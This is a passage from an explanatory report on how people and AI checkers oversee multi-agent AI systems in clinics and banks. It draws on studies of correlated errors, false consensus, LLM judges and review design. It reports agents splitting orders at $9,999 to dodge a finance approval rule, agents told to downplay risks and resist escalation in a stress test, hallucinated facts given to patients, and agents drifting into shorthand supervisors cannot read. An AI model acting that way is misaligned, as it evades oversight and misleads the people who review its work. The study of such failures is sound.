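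That is roughly 1,500 trades and $170,000 per second. At ten seconds per trade, one person would have needed about 15 months without a break to approve them all. Someone could have approved the 212 customer orders in the time available, at one every 13 seconds, but that would not have caught the fault, because the orders were correct and the software carried them out wrongly. A person who approves a goal and leaves the steps to AI agents can miss errors in the same way.

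Knight had people on the loop, but its monitoring system relied on them to notice problems and raised no automatic alarm about the firm's total exposure. When staff tried to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code there too and increased the losses.

The Knight account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The firm built up positions of about $6.65 billion, an average of $2.5 million per second, so an automatic stop at the limit could have triggered within about a second.

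Brokers now rely heavily on limits that people set before trading begins. US rules already required such limits in 2012. Software rejects orders that are too large, too far from the market price or beyond the firm's capital limit. A kill switch cancels outstanding orders and blocks new ones. Exchanges also have automatic stops. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, one futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover.

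An enforced limit is safer than a warning that a person can dismiss. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. British regulators found that automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up with a long list of warnings, and the rest of the order went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled it.

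Automatic stops can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, they halted trading in American shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading. The stops also catch only errors that involve an unusual size, price or number of orders. A bank could use a similar limit to stop its agents if they suddenly refused hundreds of loans, but the limit would not catch a single wrong refusal like the electrician's.

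## How several agents make errors harder to see

In nearly all the reviewer experiments described so far, people received advice from one system at a time. Review becomes harder when several agents divide the work. An early mistake is already part of the finished work when it reaches the reviewer, and agreement among agents can look like confirmation. The agents also produce a longer record than the reviewer can read, and she may not know which of their outputs is the decision.

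*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways a group of agents can fail even if each agent is safe on its own. The analysis, written for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, covers systems in which one organisation, such as a hospital or bank, controls all the agents. Its examples are invented, and it does not estimate how often each failure occurs.

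### Errors pass down the chain

Suppose a task takes five steps, each step is right 98% of the time, and no step can repair an earlier mistake. The result is right only if all five steps are right:

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.904

If five agents work in sequence and each errs in 2% of cases, the result is wrong in nearly 10% of cases, assuming that errors are independent and no later agent corrects them. With ten steps, it would be wrong in 18%. For a five-step chain to be right 98% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.6% of the time.

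Of 10,000 cases, about 961 end up wrong, and in most of those (776) the first mistake happens before the last step. A reviewer who only compares the last agent's output with that agent's input would not find the original mistake in any of the 776.

The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently. If the agents tend to fail on the same hard cases, such as blurred documents, fewer cases go wrong overall, and if their failures coincide completely, the chain is right 98% of the time. The calculation also assumes, too pessimistically, that later agents never correct earlier errors. But Reid and colleagues expect such corrections to be uncommon, because an LLM agent typically accepts a flawed input that a human colleague might question.

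Reid and colleagues give an example of what they call a cascading reliability failure. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K, and other agents then order materials, rearrange the factory's schedule and book lorries for ten times the real demand. The forecasting agent had analysed the market well, but they warn that language models can do a difficult task expertly and fail at a simpler one alongside it. A reviewer therefore cannot infer from a sophisticated analysis that the agent read the figures correctly.

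The same thing happened to the electrician when the document agent missed his second bank account. His score, the recommendation and the refusal letter all match the income the agent extracted, so a loan officer who compares them with one another finds no contradiction.

An error can also arise between two agents when both do their own tasks correctly. Reid and colleagues call this an inter-agent communication failure. Suppose the document agent marks the electrician's income as "verified" because it matches the statements he sent, and the scoring agent then treats that figure as his entire income. A reviewer who checked each agent's work separately could approve both.

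### Agreement that proves little

Hospitals might hope to catch such errors by putting the same question to several agents. Suppose three agents each decide whether the woman in the clinic has a kidney infection, and the system takes the majority answer. Each agent is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or all three of them are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

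If their errors coincide completely, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the hospital gains nothing from the two extra agents. Suppose instead that the three agents give the same answer in half of all cases because of something they have in common, and err independently in the other half. The majority is then wrong in 6.4% of cases, the average of 10% and 2.8%.

Overlap has a much larger effect on what the reviewer can conclude when all three agents agree:

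| How the agents err | Majority answer is wrong | Unanimous answer is wrong | Share of wrong majorities that are unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.8% | 0.1% | 4% |
| As one in half of cases | 6.4% | 5.8% | 79% |
| Always as one | 10% | 10% | 100% |

If the agents are independent, a unanimous answer is almost certainly right, and when the majority is wrong, at least one agent nearly always disagrees, which could alert the reviewer. With partial overlap, about one unanimous answer in 17 is wrong, and a reviewer who looked only at cases where the agents disagreed would miss 79% of the wrong answers.

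Agents that run on the same or similar models can make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse. In their example, a company adapts five fraud-detection agents from one base model. Fraudsters find a way of writing that the base model misclassifies, so all five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. In the invented bank, the document agent and the fraud agent could both accept the same forged statement for this reason.

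Models from different companies can also make the same mistake if they receive the same faulty information. If the history agent leaves warfarin out of its summary, three unrelated models that read the summary will all rate the antibiotic as safe.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of how often language models make the same mistake. It used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first collection and 42% in the second. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have given 33% and 13%.

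Models from the same company shared more errors, but more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A bank that buys the two best models may therefore find that their errors overlap more than it expects.

Some of this overlap comes from the questions, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this with 38 newer models and ten sets of test questions. Their score is 0 if two models fail together no more than expected by chance, given their error rates and how tempting each wrong answer is, and 1 if they share as many failures as possible. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. Even the least similar pairs shared more failures than chance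 would explain, but the excess was about half as large.

Tieman and Markou judged two models' similarity by whether a compression program found common patterns in their replies to unrelated prompts. Comparing the meaning of the replies did not help predict shared failures. Pairs whose replies differed most in meaning shared about as many failures as pairs whose replies differed least. A hospital therefore can't assume that two agents are independent because their replies differ in meaning. The results also don't show that choosing dissimilar models would improve a group's answers, a question Tieman and Markou leave to later research.

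Shared errors can cancel the benefit of a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The weaker models in the group explain only part of this gap. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

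All of these figures come from test questions, and the overlap on patient records or loan files could be higher or lower.

Overlap between models also matters when the agents belong to different institutions. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each employer had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not every rejection was an error. But if lenders' models overlap in the same way, a second bank could make the same mistake with the electrician's application.

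### False consensus

Agents can also reinforce one another's errors. Suppose the clinic runs three diagnosis agents in turn, and each reads the earlier answers. The first proposes a bladder infection and the second agrees. The third would otherwise have questioned the diagnosis because of the patient's fever, but it agrees because the first two did. Reid and colleagues call this conformity bias. They link it to the tendency of language models to be too agreeable, and warn that it can produce a firm consensus on a claim in which no agent had much confidence. Voting doesn't prevent it if the agents can see one another's votes.

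Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, tested how discussion affects agents that are supposed to differ. Their agents represented the intake desk, the provider and the scheduler at an outpatient clinic. Each agent rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and the provider's overtime from 1 to 9, then revised its ratings over three rounds after seeing the other agents' ratings.

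Before the discussion, each agent gave more weight than its colleagues to the concern that matched its role in all 12 comparisons (three agents in four conditions). After the agents exchanged arguments, this pattern clearly held in one comparison, reversed in three and was uncertain in eight. When they exchanged only numbers, it clearly held in three and reversed in six. A manager who read the final ratings as the views of three stakeholders would often have been wrong about each stakeholder's priorities.

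When the clinic faced heavy overtime, the agents' ratings differed more after the discussion than before. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that the agents lost their assigned priorities than that they reached a consensus. It also used a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and larger models may keep to their roles better.

People are more easily swayed when several AI systems agree. For *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 people in Japan through a crowdsourcing site. Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind, predicting whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They first answered alone, then read advice from one, three or five AIs and gave a final answer. The AIs were simple statistical models, each right in 70% of cases, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

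The table shows how often people who had started with the right answer kept it when most of a three-AI panel was wrong.

| Task | All three AIs were wrong | Two were wrong and one dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

People also became more confident after unanimous advice and less confident after divided advice. But dissent also made them less likely to accept correct advice from the majority. When participants were wrong about someone's income, they switched to the right answer 90% of the time if all the AIs gave it and 46% of the time if only a majority did.

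Tsuchiya and Baba did not randomly assign unanimous advice to cases. Cases that misled all three AIs may also have been more misleading to people, which would exaggerate the effect of agreement. The participants were also not clinicians or loan officers. Still, the gap was large in all three tasks and suggests that reviewers are less likely to catch an error when all the agents agree on it.

Following a unanimous panel can be sensible. In this experiment, the AIs were more accurate when they agreed, so people who deferred to them often did better. But deferring is risky when a reviewer can see only that the agents agree, not whether they had independent reasons to.

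### A record too long to read

A reviewer could look for those grounds in the agents' messages, but there may be far too many to read. Suppose each of the seven steps in the invented clinic produces 400 words of instructions, search results and replies. That makes 2,800 words per prescription, or about 12 minutes of reading. A physician who signs 25 prescriptions a day would need nearly five hours to read everything. If she spent 15 seconds on each record, as specialists in the Chinese hospital trial did on a chatbot's report, she would read about 2% of it.

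If agents can all message one another, the record of their messages grows faster than the number of agents. Five agents form 10 pairs that might exchange messages, and ten form 45.

Much of what the agents write may be about each other's arguments rather than the patient or clinic. In one condition of the outpatient experiment, Boresta and colleagues raised the average waiting time shown to the agents. The agents had to list the clinic facts they used, and only 9% of their valid replies listed the waiting time. But in the second and third rounds of discussion, across all conditions, 96% of valid replies cited another agent's argument. Someone checking how the agents handled the longer waits would have had to search through many replies that didn't mention waiting time.

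A summary is quicker to read than the full record, but a person or an agent has to decide what to leave out. Reid and colleagues note that condensing an agent's past observations can lose information. They also suggest that agents which communicate only with one another might drift into a shorthand that supervisors cannot understand. The full record is useful for investigating a known mistake, since an investigator can spend a day on one case, but it is much less useful for catching a mistake before a prescription goes out.

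### No single output is the decision

Reviewers know what to check when a single system handles a case, but they may not when several agents do, because the choice that decides the case may not appear in any one agent's output.

In the outpatient experiment, no agent chose a schedule. Boresta and colleagues turned the agents' ratings into weights, and a mathematical program found the best schedule for those weights. With the average ratings from one condition, the program produced a schedule in which seven patients waited 50 minutes in total, the provider was idle for 15 minutes and overtime was 6 minutes. When the researchers allowed for the spread in the ratings, it produced one with 23 minutes of waiting, 25 of idle time and 16 of overtime. Both schedules look reasonable, so a manager who approved either one would probably not notice that the agents' ratings had determined how long patients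 wait.

Such ratings and choices are useful only if they are reasonably stable. In a second experiment, Boresta and colleagues had agents choose between two ways of running an emergency department. One always had shorter waits, while the other kept a unit for minor injuries open for fewer hours. The agents represented patients, physicians or operations staff and ran on two Qwen3.5 models, both larger than the one in the outpatient experiment.

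When the researchers repeated a request exactly, an agent made the same choice 75% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and role. When they swapped the order of the two options, it chose the same option only 19% to 61% of the time. The agents strongly favoured whichever option came first. Even agents using the larger model picked it in 69% to 82% of comparisons, whereas a stable preference would have given 50%.

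A hospital that tested its agents by running the same case twice would overestimate their consistency. Three agents with different roles could also agree on an option just because it was listed first, and a reviewer might mistake this for agreement among patients, physicians and managers.

Boresta and colleagues found that allowing for the uncertainty in the agents' inconsistent preferences, instead of using the average, changed the hospital's choice in 10 of 16 outpatient comparisons and 5 of 6 emergency department comparisons. In one emergency department comparison, the minor injuries unit would open for 18 fewer hours a week and patients would wait about one minute longer on average. The researchers recommend auditing such preferences before using them in healthcare decisions. Their largest model was small by late-2026 standards, so the best current models may be more consistent.

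A decision can also go wrong because agents fail to identify what information other agents need. Reid and colleagues call this deficient theory of mind, after the psychological term for the ability to work out what others know and want. In the clinic, the diagnosis agent replaces the first antibiotic with nitrofurantoin, which is unsuitable for patients with badly impaired kidneys. The history agent has a poor kidney result but left it out of the summary. It isn't notified of the drug change, and the diagnosis agent has no indication that the result exists. The physician sees a drug that passed the interaction check, and nothing in the draft order suggests that information is missing.

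The remaining failure in the analysis is mixed motive dynamics, in which agents pursue separate targets that conflict. Reid and colleagues imagine a shop where one agent keeps products available and another limits the cash tied up in stock. The second agent requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Each agent does well on its own target, but the approval rule no longer protects the company.

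A bank could create a similar conflict by judging its fraud agent on how little fraud gets through and its document agent on how quickly it finishes files. The fraud agent would ask for more proof at the slightest doubt, and the document agent would close files that take too long. Honest applicants could then lose their loans without being refused, as the electrician did when he missed the request for documents.

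Asking the agents who was responsible may not help. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired 800 agents in a game that 764 people had already played. Each partner chose one of nine locations. Farther locations offered larger rewards but carried a greater risk of attack by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the result, and each partner then divided the credit or blame.

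Like people, the agents moved towards their partner's level of risk, but unlike people, they showed no detectable response to their partner's latest move. People who gave more weight to their partner's preference were less inclined to claim credit and avoid blame. This link was weaker among the agents and disappeared once the researchers allowed for the distance between the partners' choices. An observer could therefore tell little about how far an agent had compromised from how it divided credit and blame.

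The agents split responsibility evenly in 74% of their ratings. An even split is defensible because both choices counted equally towards the midpoint, but it would not help an investigator find out which agent had led the pair into danger. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since agents accepted more responsibility when they had chosen the riskier location. The experiment used one older model, Llama-3.3-70B, and collected ratings rather than written explanations. Okada and colleagues still caution against relying on agents' reports about themselves for oversight.

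### When several agents do better

Several agents can still be more accurate than one because voting or averaging can correct individual errors, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge. Even in the example where the three agents act as a single agent in half of cases, the vote reduces the error rate from 10% to 6.4%. This benefits patients, provided the reviewer does not treat a unanimous answer as proof.

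A vote helps only on questions that each agent usually gets right. If three independent agents are each wrong about an unusual kind of patient 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong in about 65% of such cases.

Dividing a task among specialists helps if each step becomes reliable enough to offset the added chances of error. Suppose one agent handles a whole loan application correctly 85% of the time. Five specialists that each succeed 98% of the time get 90% of applications right, so the bank should prefer them to the single agent. If each succeeds only 96% of the time, they get 82% right and the single agent is better. The break-even point is about 96.8% per step.

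Specialist agents are most useful when they have different information. In the clinic, the interaction agent is useful if it consults a drug database that the diagnosis agent does not use. In the bank, a second agent that read the same statements as the document agent would probably miss the electrician's missing account, but one that got a list of his accounts from a credit bureau could find it, even if it ran on the same model.

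Advice from more than one AI can also improve people's decisions on some tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants predicted income more accurately with three AIs than with one (73.7% against 70.6%), and also second dates (a median of 68% against 64%), but they were not significantly better at predicting reoffending. Five AIs brought no significant improvement over one in any task. When the five split three to two, people did no better after reading the advice than before.

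For 98.4% of the questions in the test on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the vote got far fewer right. A group of agents often produces the right answer, but someone has to recognise it. Debate is one proposed way to bring it out, and should work best when one agent has a fact that the others lack but can check, such as a patient's kidney result. It is less promising among similar models, since research that Reid and colleagues cite found that their debates can simply settle on the majority view.

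Debate is also better suited to finding facts than to representing different groups. When the task is to find a fact, it does no harm for mistaken agents to give way, but agents representing patients, physicians and managers are used because their views differ. Boresta and colleagues found that averaging the agents' ratings without discussion kept all 12 of the original differences between roles, although it also moved the ratings closer together.

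## Using AI agents to check other agents

People miss many errors in AI output and cannot read everything that a group of agents writes. One proposed remedy is to have other agents check every output first, release those that seem sound and send the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer may never see the errors that the checking agents release, so the proposal depends on how many errors those agents catch.

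### Tiered Agentic Oversight

The best-known medical design copies a hospital's hierarchy, in which a nurse refers a worrying case to a physician and the physician refers it to a specialist. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, gave these roles to language models. Their system, TAO, works in five steps:

1. A recruiting agent reads the case and lists the expertise it needs, such as a pharmacist or a cardiologist.
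2. A routing agent assigns each expert agent to a tier. The first tier (up to three agents) screens for obvious risks, the second (up to two) reviews the case in depth, and the third (one agent) handles the most complex cases.
3. Starting at the lowest tier, each agent rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical. It gives reasons, a confidence score from 0 to 1, and a recommendation on whether the case should move up. Agents in the same tier can discuss the case for up to three turns.
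4. If any agent in the tier recommends escalation, or the tier agrees on it, the next tier accepts or rejects the case. The second tier accepted 85% of the cases it was offered and the third accepted 70%.
5. A final agent reads all the opinions and issues a risk level and a recommendation.

In one example, a physician asks for help with a text message apologising to a patient for prescribing the wrong medicine. The patient is 21, has a pacemaker and is on dialysis at home. The first two tiers rated the risk as high. The final agent raised it to critical and recommended investigating the error immediately.

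TAO can also request a clinician's input. Kim, Jeong and colleagues write that predefined conditions trigger this request, but their published algorithm contains no such rule. In the cases where TAO made the request, its agents tended to be more confident, and most of the ratings with confidence above 0.90 were for high or critical risk. The researchers conclude that TAO requests help when the stakes are high, not just when its agents are unsure. That is sensible, but a case that the agents confidently and wrongly rate as low risk would probably not be referred to a clinician.

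The researchers compared TAO with single models and other groups of agents on five safety benchmarks. The table shows results for four of the benchmarks, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | TAO | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical red teaming | Replying appropriately to prompts that tend to provoke unsafe, false or privacy-breaching answers | 64.6% | 60.6% |
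| SafetyBench | Answering multiple-choice questions about physical and mental health | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| Medical Triage | Choosing the action that fits a given ethical principle when resources are scarce | 62.0% | 57.1% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Resisting images designed to provoke unsafe health advice | 90.3% | 89.2% |

On the fifth, MedSafetyBench, TAO scored 4.85 and the best alternative 4.81. The paper describes lower scores as safer but marks the highest as the best, so this result is hard to interpret. TAO's leads on SafetyBench and MM-SafetyBench are smaller than the reported margins of error. Language models graded the answers on MedSafetyBench and the red-teaming test, so part of the evidence for machine review depends on models grading reliably.

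These benchmarks test whether TAO's own answers are safe, not how many of another agent's mistakes it catches. In a stress test that comes closer to measuring this, the researchers told some of the agents to play down risks and resist escalation. TAO's safety score fell as they added more of these agents, but it stayed above those of two rival systems.

Removing the first tier's agents reduced safety more than removing those of any other tier, and putting the strongest models there worked almost as well as using them throughout. If a hospital screens with a cheap model and saves its best one for hard cases, the best model will never see a case that the cheap one wrongly clears.

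The evidence from real clinicians comes from six doctors and 20 written triage cases, with no patients involved. TAO alone got 8 of the 20 right, or 40%, while the doctors averaged 51.8%. The doctors' feedback raised TAO's score to 12 by correcting 4 of its 12 wrong answers, a catch rate of 33%. It changed none of the 8 right answers to wrong ones, so the false override rate was zero. The doctors agreed moderately on whether a case had needed a person, but very little on whether TAO's recommendations were appropriate.

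### Checking a diagnosis against clinical guidelines

A checker can also estimate the probability that an agent's diagnosis is right. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called GLEAN.

Suppose an agent concludes that a patient has diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel. GLEAN retrieves a guideline on diverticulitis and goes through the agent's steps, such as taking the history, examining the abdomen and ordering a scan. For each step, a language model answers whether the step fits the guideline, and GLEAN records the probability, *s*, that the model assigns to "yes". It converts *s* into log odds, *x* = log(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which are positive if "yes" is more likely than "no". It then adds up the steps, giving each one half the weight of the next:

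*S* = *x*(last step) + ½ *x*(step before) + ¼ *x*(step before that) + …

The total is not yet a probability, because language models' ratings are often too confident. GLEAN therefore fits two constants, *w* and *b*, to 100 cases in which the researchers know whether the diagnosis was right:

probability that the diagnosis is right = 1 / (1 + e^−(*wS* + *b*))

For example, if three steps have *s* values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9, their log odds are 1.39, −0.41 and 2.20, and *S* is 2.34. If *w* is 0.8 and *b* is −1, the diagnosis has a 71% chance of being right.

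The fuller version combines ratings from three guidelines. When the result is uncertain, it uses another guideline and checks whether the agent's steps fit a different diagnosis just as well. In the invented clinic, this check could show that the evidence for a bladder infection also fits a kidney infection.

Zhang, Seedat and colleagues tested GLEAN on hospital records of patients with diverticulitis, an inflamed gallbladder or an inflamed pancreas. Given one right and one wrong diagnosis, GLEAN scored the right one higher 99%, 96% and 91% of the time for the three diseases respectively, where guessing would give 50%. An ordinary LLM judge, a language model that simply grades the answer, did so 82%, 75% and 77% of the time.

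The guideline text accounted for much of the improvement. In a test with a smaller model, the figure was 63% with an empty guideline, 76% with a short abstract and 86% with the full text.

Half of the diagnoses in the test set were wrong. Among the half that GLEAN scored highest with the extra checks, about 11% were wrong. A hospital that released these diagnoses without review would therefore have a far lower error rate than if it released all of the agent's diagnoses, but it would still release errors.

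Three clinicians reviewed 50 of the agent's cases with GLEAN's scores beside each step and rated its overall usefulness at 4.67 out of 5. They said the scores helped them see where to look. The study didn't test whether they caught more errors with the scores than without them.

### A filter for invented facts

*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler check, a filter that removed invented facts from what an agent said to a patient. The agent, an open-source system called OpenManus, questioned a patient and made a diagnosis in each of 214 simulated consultations. Both the agent and the filter used Meta's Llama-4, an older model.

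The agent produced 728 hallucinations, in which it assumed an answer the patient had not given or invented a test result. The filter blocked 532 (73%) of them. The researchers classed the other 196, which occurred in 149 (69.6%) of the consultations, as affecting the diagnosis.

Each consultation had 3.4 hallucinations on average, so a filter can block most hallucinations and still leave at least one in most consultations. If every hallucination has a 73% chance of being blocked, independently of the others, the filter blocks all 3.4 in only about a third of consultations (0.73^3.4 ≈ 0.34). For 95% of consultations to have none left, the filter would have to block about 98.5% of hallucinations.

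Liu, Carrero and colleagues counted a hallucination as affecting the diagnosis whenever the agent treated it as fact when talking to the patient, so the 69.6% figure is not the share of diagnoses that were wrong. Diagnoses were not significantly less accurate in the affected consultations. The researchers suggest that hallucinations may have prompted the agent to gather more information.

Better instructions and more tool use reduced hallucinations from 728 to 461. The filter blocked 367 of these, and the share of affected consultations fell to 36.0%. The paper's headline figure, that safeguards resolved 89.9% of hallucinations, includes the effect of the better instructions and tool use, so it is not the filter's catch rate.

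### An LLM judge at the Mayo Clinic

The strongest evidence for machine review comes from a study of chatbot replies to real patients. Between March and August 2026, 112 surgical patients at two Mayo Clinic sites sent a chatbot 1,285 questions and remarks about topics such as fasting, medicines and recovery. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026), two physicians independently assessed each reply and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary. An LLM judge then assessed the same replies.

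The judge sorted replies into four categories based on whether the question was within the chatbot's scope and whether the chatbot handled it properly. It chose the same category as the physicians 93.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.852.

| | Judge passed it | Judge flagged it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians considered the reply right | 878 | 50 | 928 |
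| Physicians considered the reply wrong | 35 | 322 | 357 |

The judge caught 90.2% of the wrong replies and flagged 5.4% of the right ones. For comparison, junior clinicians in a different task found 15.8% of a model's hallucinations. In half of the 50 false alarms, the judge flagged a reply as incomplete or not specific enough, although the physicians had accepted it.

If physicians had read only the flagged replies, they would have read 372 instead of 1,285. Of the 913 replies that passed, 3.8% would still have been wrong, compared with 27.8% of all replies. The study was retrospective, so nobody has yet shown that this arrangement makes patients safer.

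The judge had the advantage of following the same written criteria as the physicians and being able to consult approved clinical material beyond what the chatbot had retrieved. Judges do worse on other tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement between judges and experts in many settings, but agreement varied widely with the task, the grading criteria and the model.

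*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges of German hospital documents. Depending on the model and its instructions, the judges found between 13% and 90% of the clinical errors in letters to patients. The judge that found 90% agreed least with the experts overall, probably because it raised many false alarms.

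### The argument that a second agent makes the first one safe

When a second agent checks every answer from a hospital's diagnosis agent, the hospital can rely on those checks for safety only if the two agents seldom make the same mistakes, the checker can see the original data, and someone measures how well the checker performs.

Suppose the diagnosis agent is wrong in 200 of 10,000 cases and the checker misses 10% of errors, so 20 remain. If instead half of the 200 errors come from a blind spot that both agents share, the checker misses all 100 of those and 10% of the other 100, so 110 remain.

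*OpenMedEval*, a comparison of medical language models, notes that a judge may overlook the kinds of error it also makes. But using a different model as the judge is not always necessary or sufficient. The Mayo chatbot and its judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge still caught most errors. When Zhang, Seedat and colleagues had two models check each other's diagnoses, the stronger model was the better checker of both sets, including its own.

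Some AI judges favour their own model's answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers, and its rankings of AI tools tended to be the opposite of clinical specialists' rankings. Even the combined rankings of several judges had almost no correlation with the specialists'. However, *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found no systematic self-preference in three leading models on four clinical tasks.

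A checker's access to the original data may matter more than which model it uses. A checker that reads only the history agent's summary cannot notice that warfarin is missing from it, but one with access to the pharmacy's records could. GLEAN would also miss the omission, because prescribing the dangerous antibiotic fits the guideline for a patient who takes no blood thinner. TAO's tiers by themselves add only more opinions about a case, since every agent starts from the same description.

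The hospital also has to measure how well the checker works. People can find its false alarms by reviewing the cases it flagged, but to find the errors it missed, they also need to review a random sample of released cases without knowing that those cases passed. If they find no errors in 300 released cases, the hospital can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of released cases are wrong.

An overall score can hide a complete failure on one kind of error. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of AI answers in global health, all the judges failed to recognise demographic bias, and combining them only slightly improved their agreement with people. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, recommends validating a judge on each criterion separately. The hospital should also repeat the measurements when it changes either model. In the GLEAN experiment, the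 stronger model's probability estimates became less accurate when it checked the other model's work, though it still ranked correct diagnoses above incorrect ones.

A second agent with better information and a measured catch rate can remove many of the first agent's errors, as the Mayo judge probably could. This makes the first agent's output safer, but whether it is safe enough depends on the errors that remain.

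### What is left for people

When machines review cases first, people see fewer cases, and those may be harder. TAO would send them mainly high-stakes cases, and GLEAN's scores could be used to send them cases with uncertain diagnoses. This approach depends on people being good at hard cases. The underwriters in the car-loan experiment were not good at them, though reviewers may do better where they can get new information, for example by examining the patient.

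False alarms may also take up more of physicians' time as the agents improve. At the Mayo Clinic, 87% of the judge's flags were correct because more than a quarter of the chatbot's replies were wrong. Suppose a better chatbot errs in only 1% of 10,000 replies and the judge performs as before. It would flag about 90 wrong replies and 530 right ones, so only one flag in seven would be correct. Physicians might start to dismiss the flags, as they might dismiss their own doubts about a reliable AI.

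Reviewers may also defer too readily to a confident automated verdict, as Collaco, Wood and colleagues warn. At the Mayo judge's catch rate, only one in 26 of the replies that passed would be wrong, compared with more than one in four before the check. A physician who still had to sign those replies would have good reason to read them less carefully. The hospital would then in effect have delegated them to the judge, so it should decide whether it would accept the judge's miss rate with no physician involved.

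## Design choices that help or hinder the reviewer

A hospital or bank that keeps a human reviewer has to decide when she sees the agents' answer, what information comes with it and how often she has to approve something. Several design changes that sound helpful have made reviewers faster or more confident without clearly helping them catch more errors.

### Who answers first

Cognitive forcing means making reviewers commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. A physician who has already decided that a patient's heart sounds abnormal can compare her view with the AI's answer of "normal". If she sees that answer first, she may listen for signs that the AI is right.

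Schlicker and colleagues tested this in their heart-sound experiment. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students and most of the others were resident physicians, who practise under supervision. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the recordings in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened, while the other half gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's.

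By the last block, accuracy had fallen from 81% to 58%. Because the AI was always wrong by then and there were only two possible answers, accuracy was also the share of the AI's errors that participants caught. It was 65% among participants who saw the AI's answer first and 52% among those who judged first, which is little better than guessing. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes in the system.

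The difference between the two groups is only weak evidence that judging first does harm. Each group had 24 people whose scores varied widely, and a gap of this size (about 1.7 standard errors) could easily be due to chance. But the researchers had predicted that judging first would help, and they found no sign that it did.

Participants' confidence ratings may explain this. As the AI deteriorated, those who judged first became less sure of their own unaided answers, although those answers were as accurate as before. Their trust in the AI fell more slowly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it.

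A trial with a more helpful AI also found little overall difference between the two orders. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 American physicians diagnose up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before they consulted the AI and 82% afterwards. That three-point gap could be due to chance. But physicians who saw the AI first did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient.

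Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Showing the AI's answer first made no significant difference to their final accuracy. However, when it came first with an explanation written by a language model, the share of "deferential" physicians, who were right only on cases where the AI was right, was 19 percentage points higher. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his university department, Columbia DBMI, Xu says that explanations shown first produced particularly strong deference among physicians. The evidence for this is limited, because the physicians were divided among eight combinations of order and explanation. That leaves about 19 people on each side of the comparison, so a difference of 19 points is about four people.

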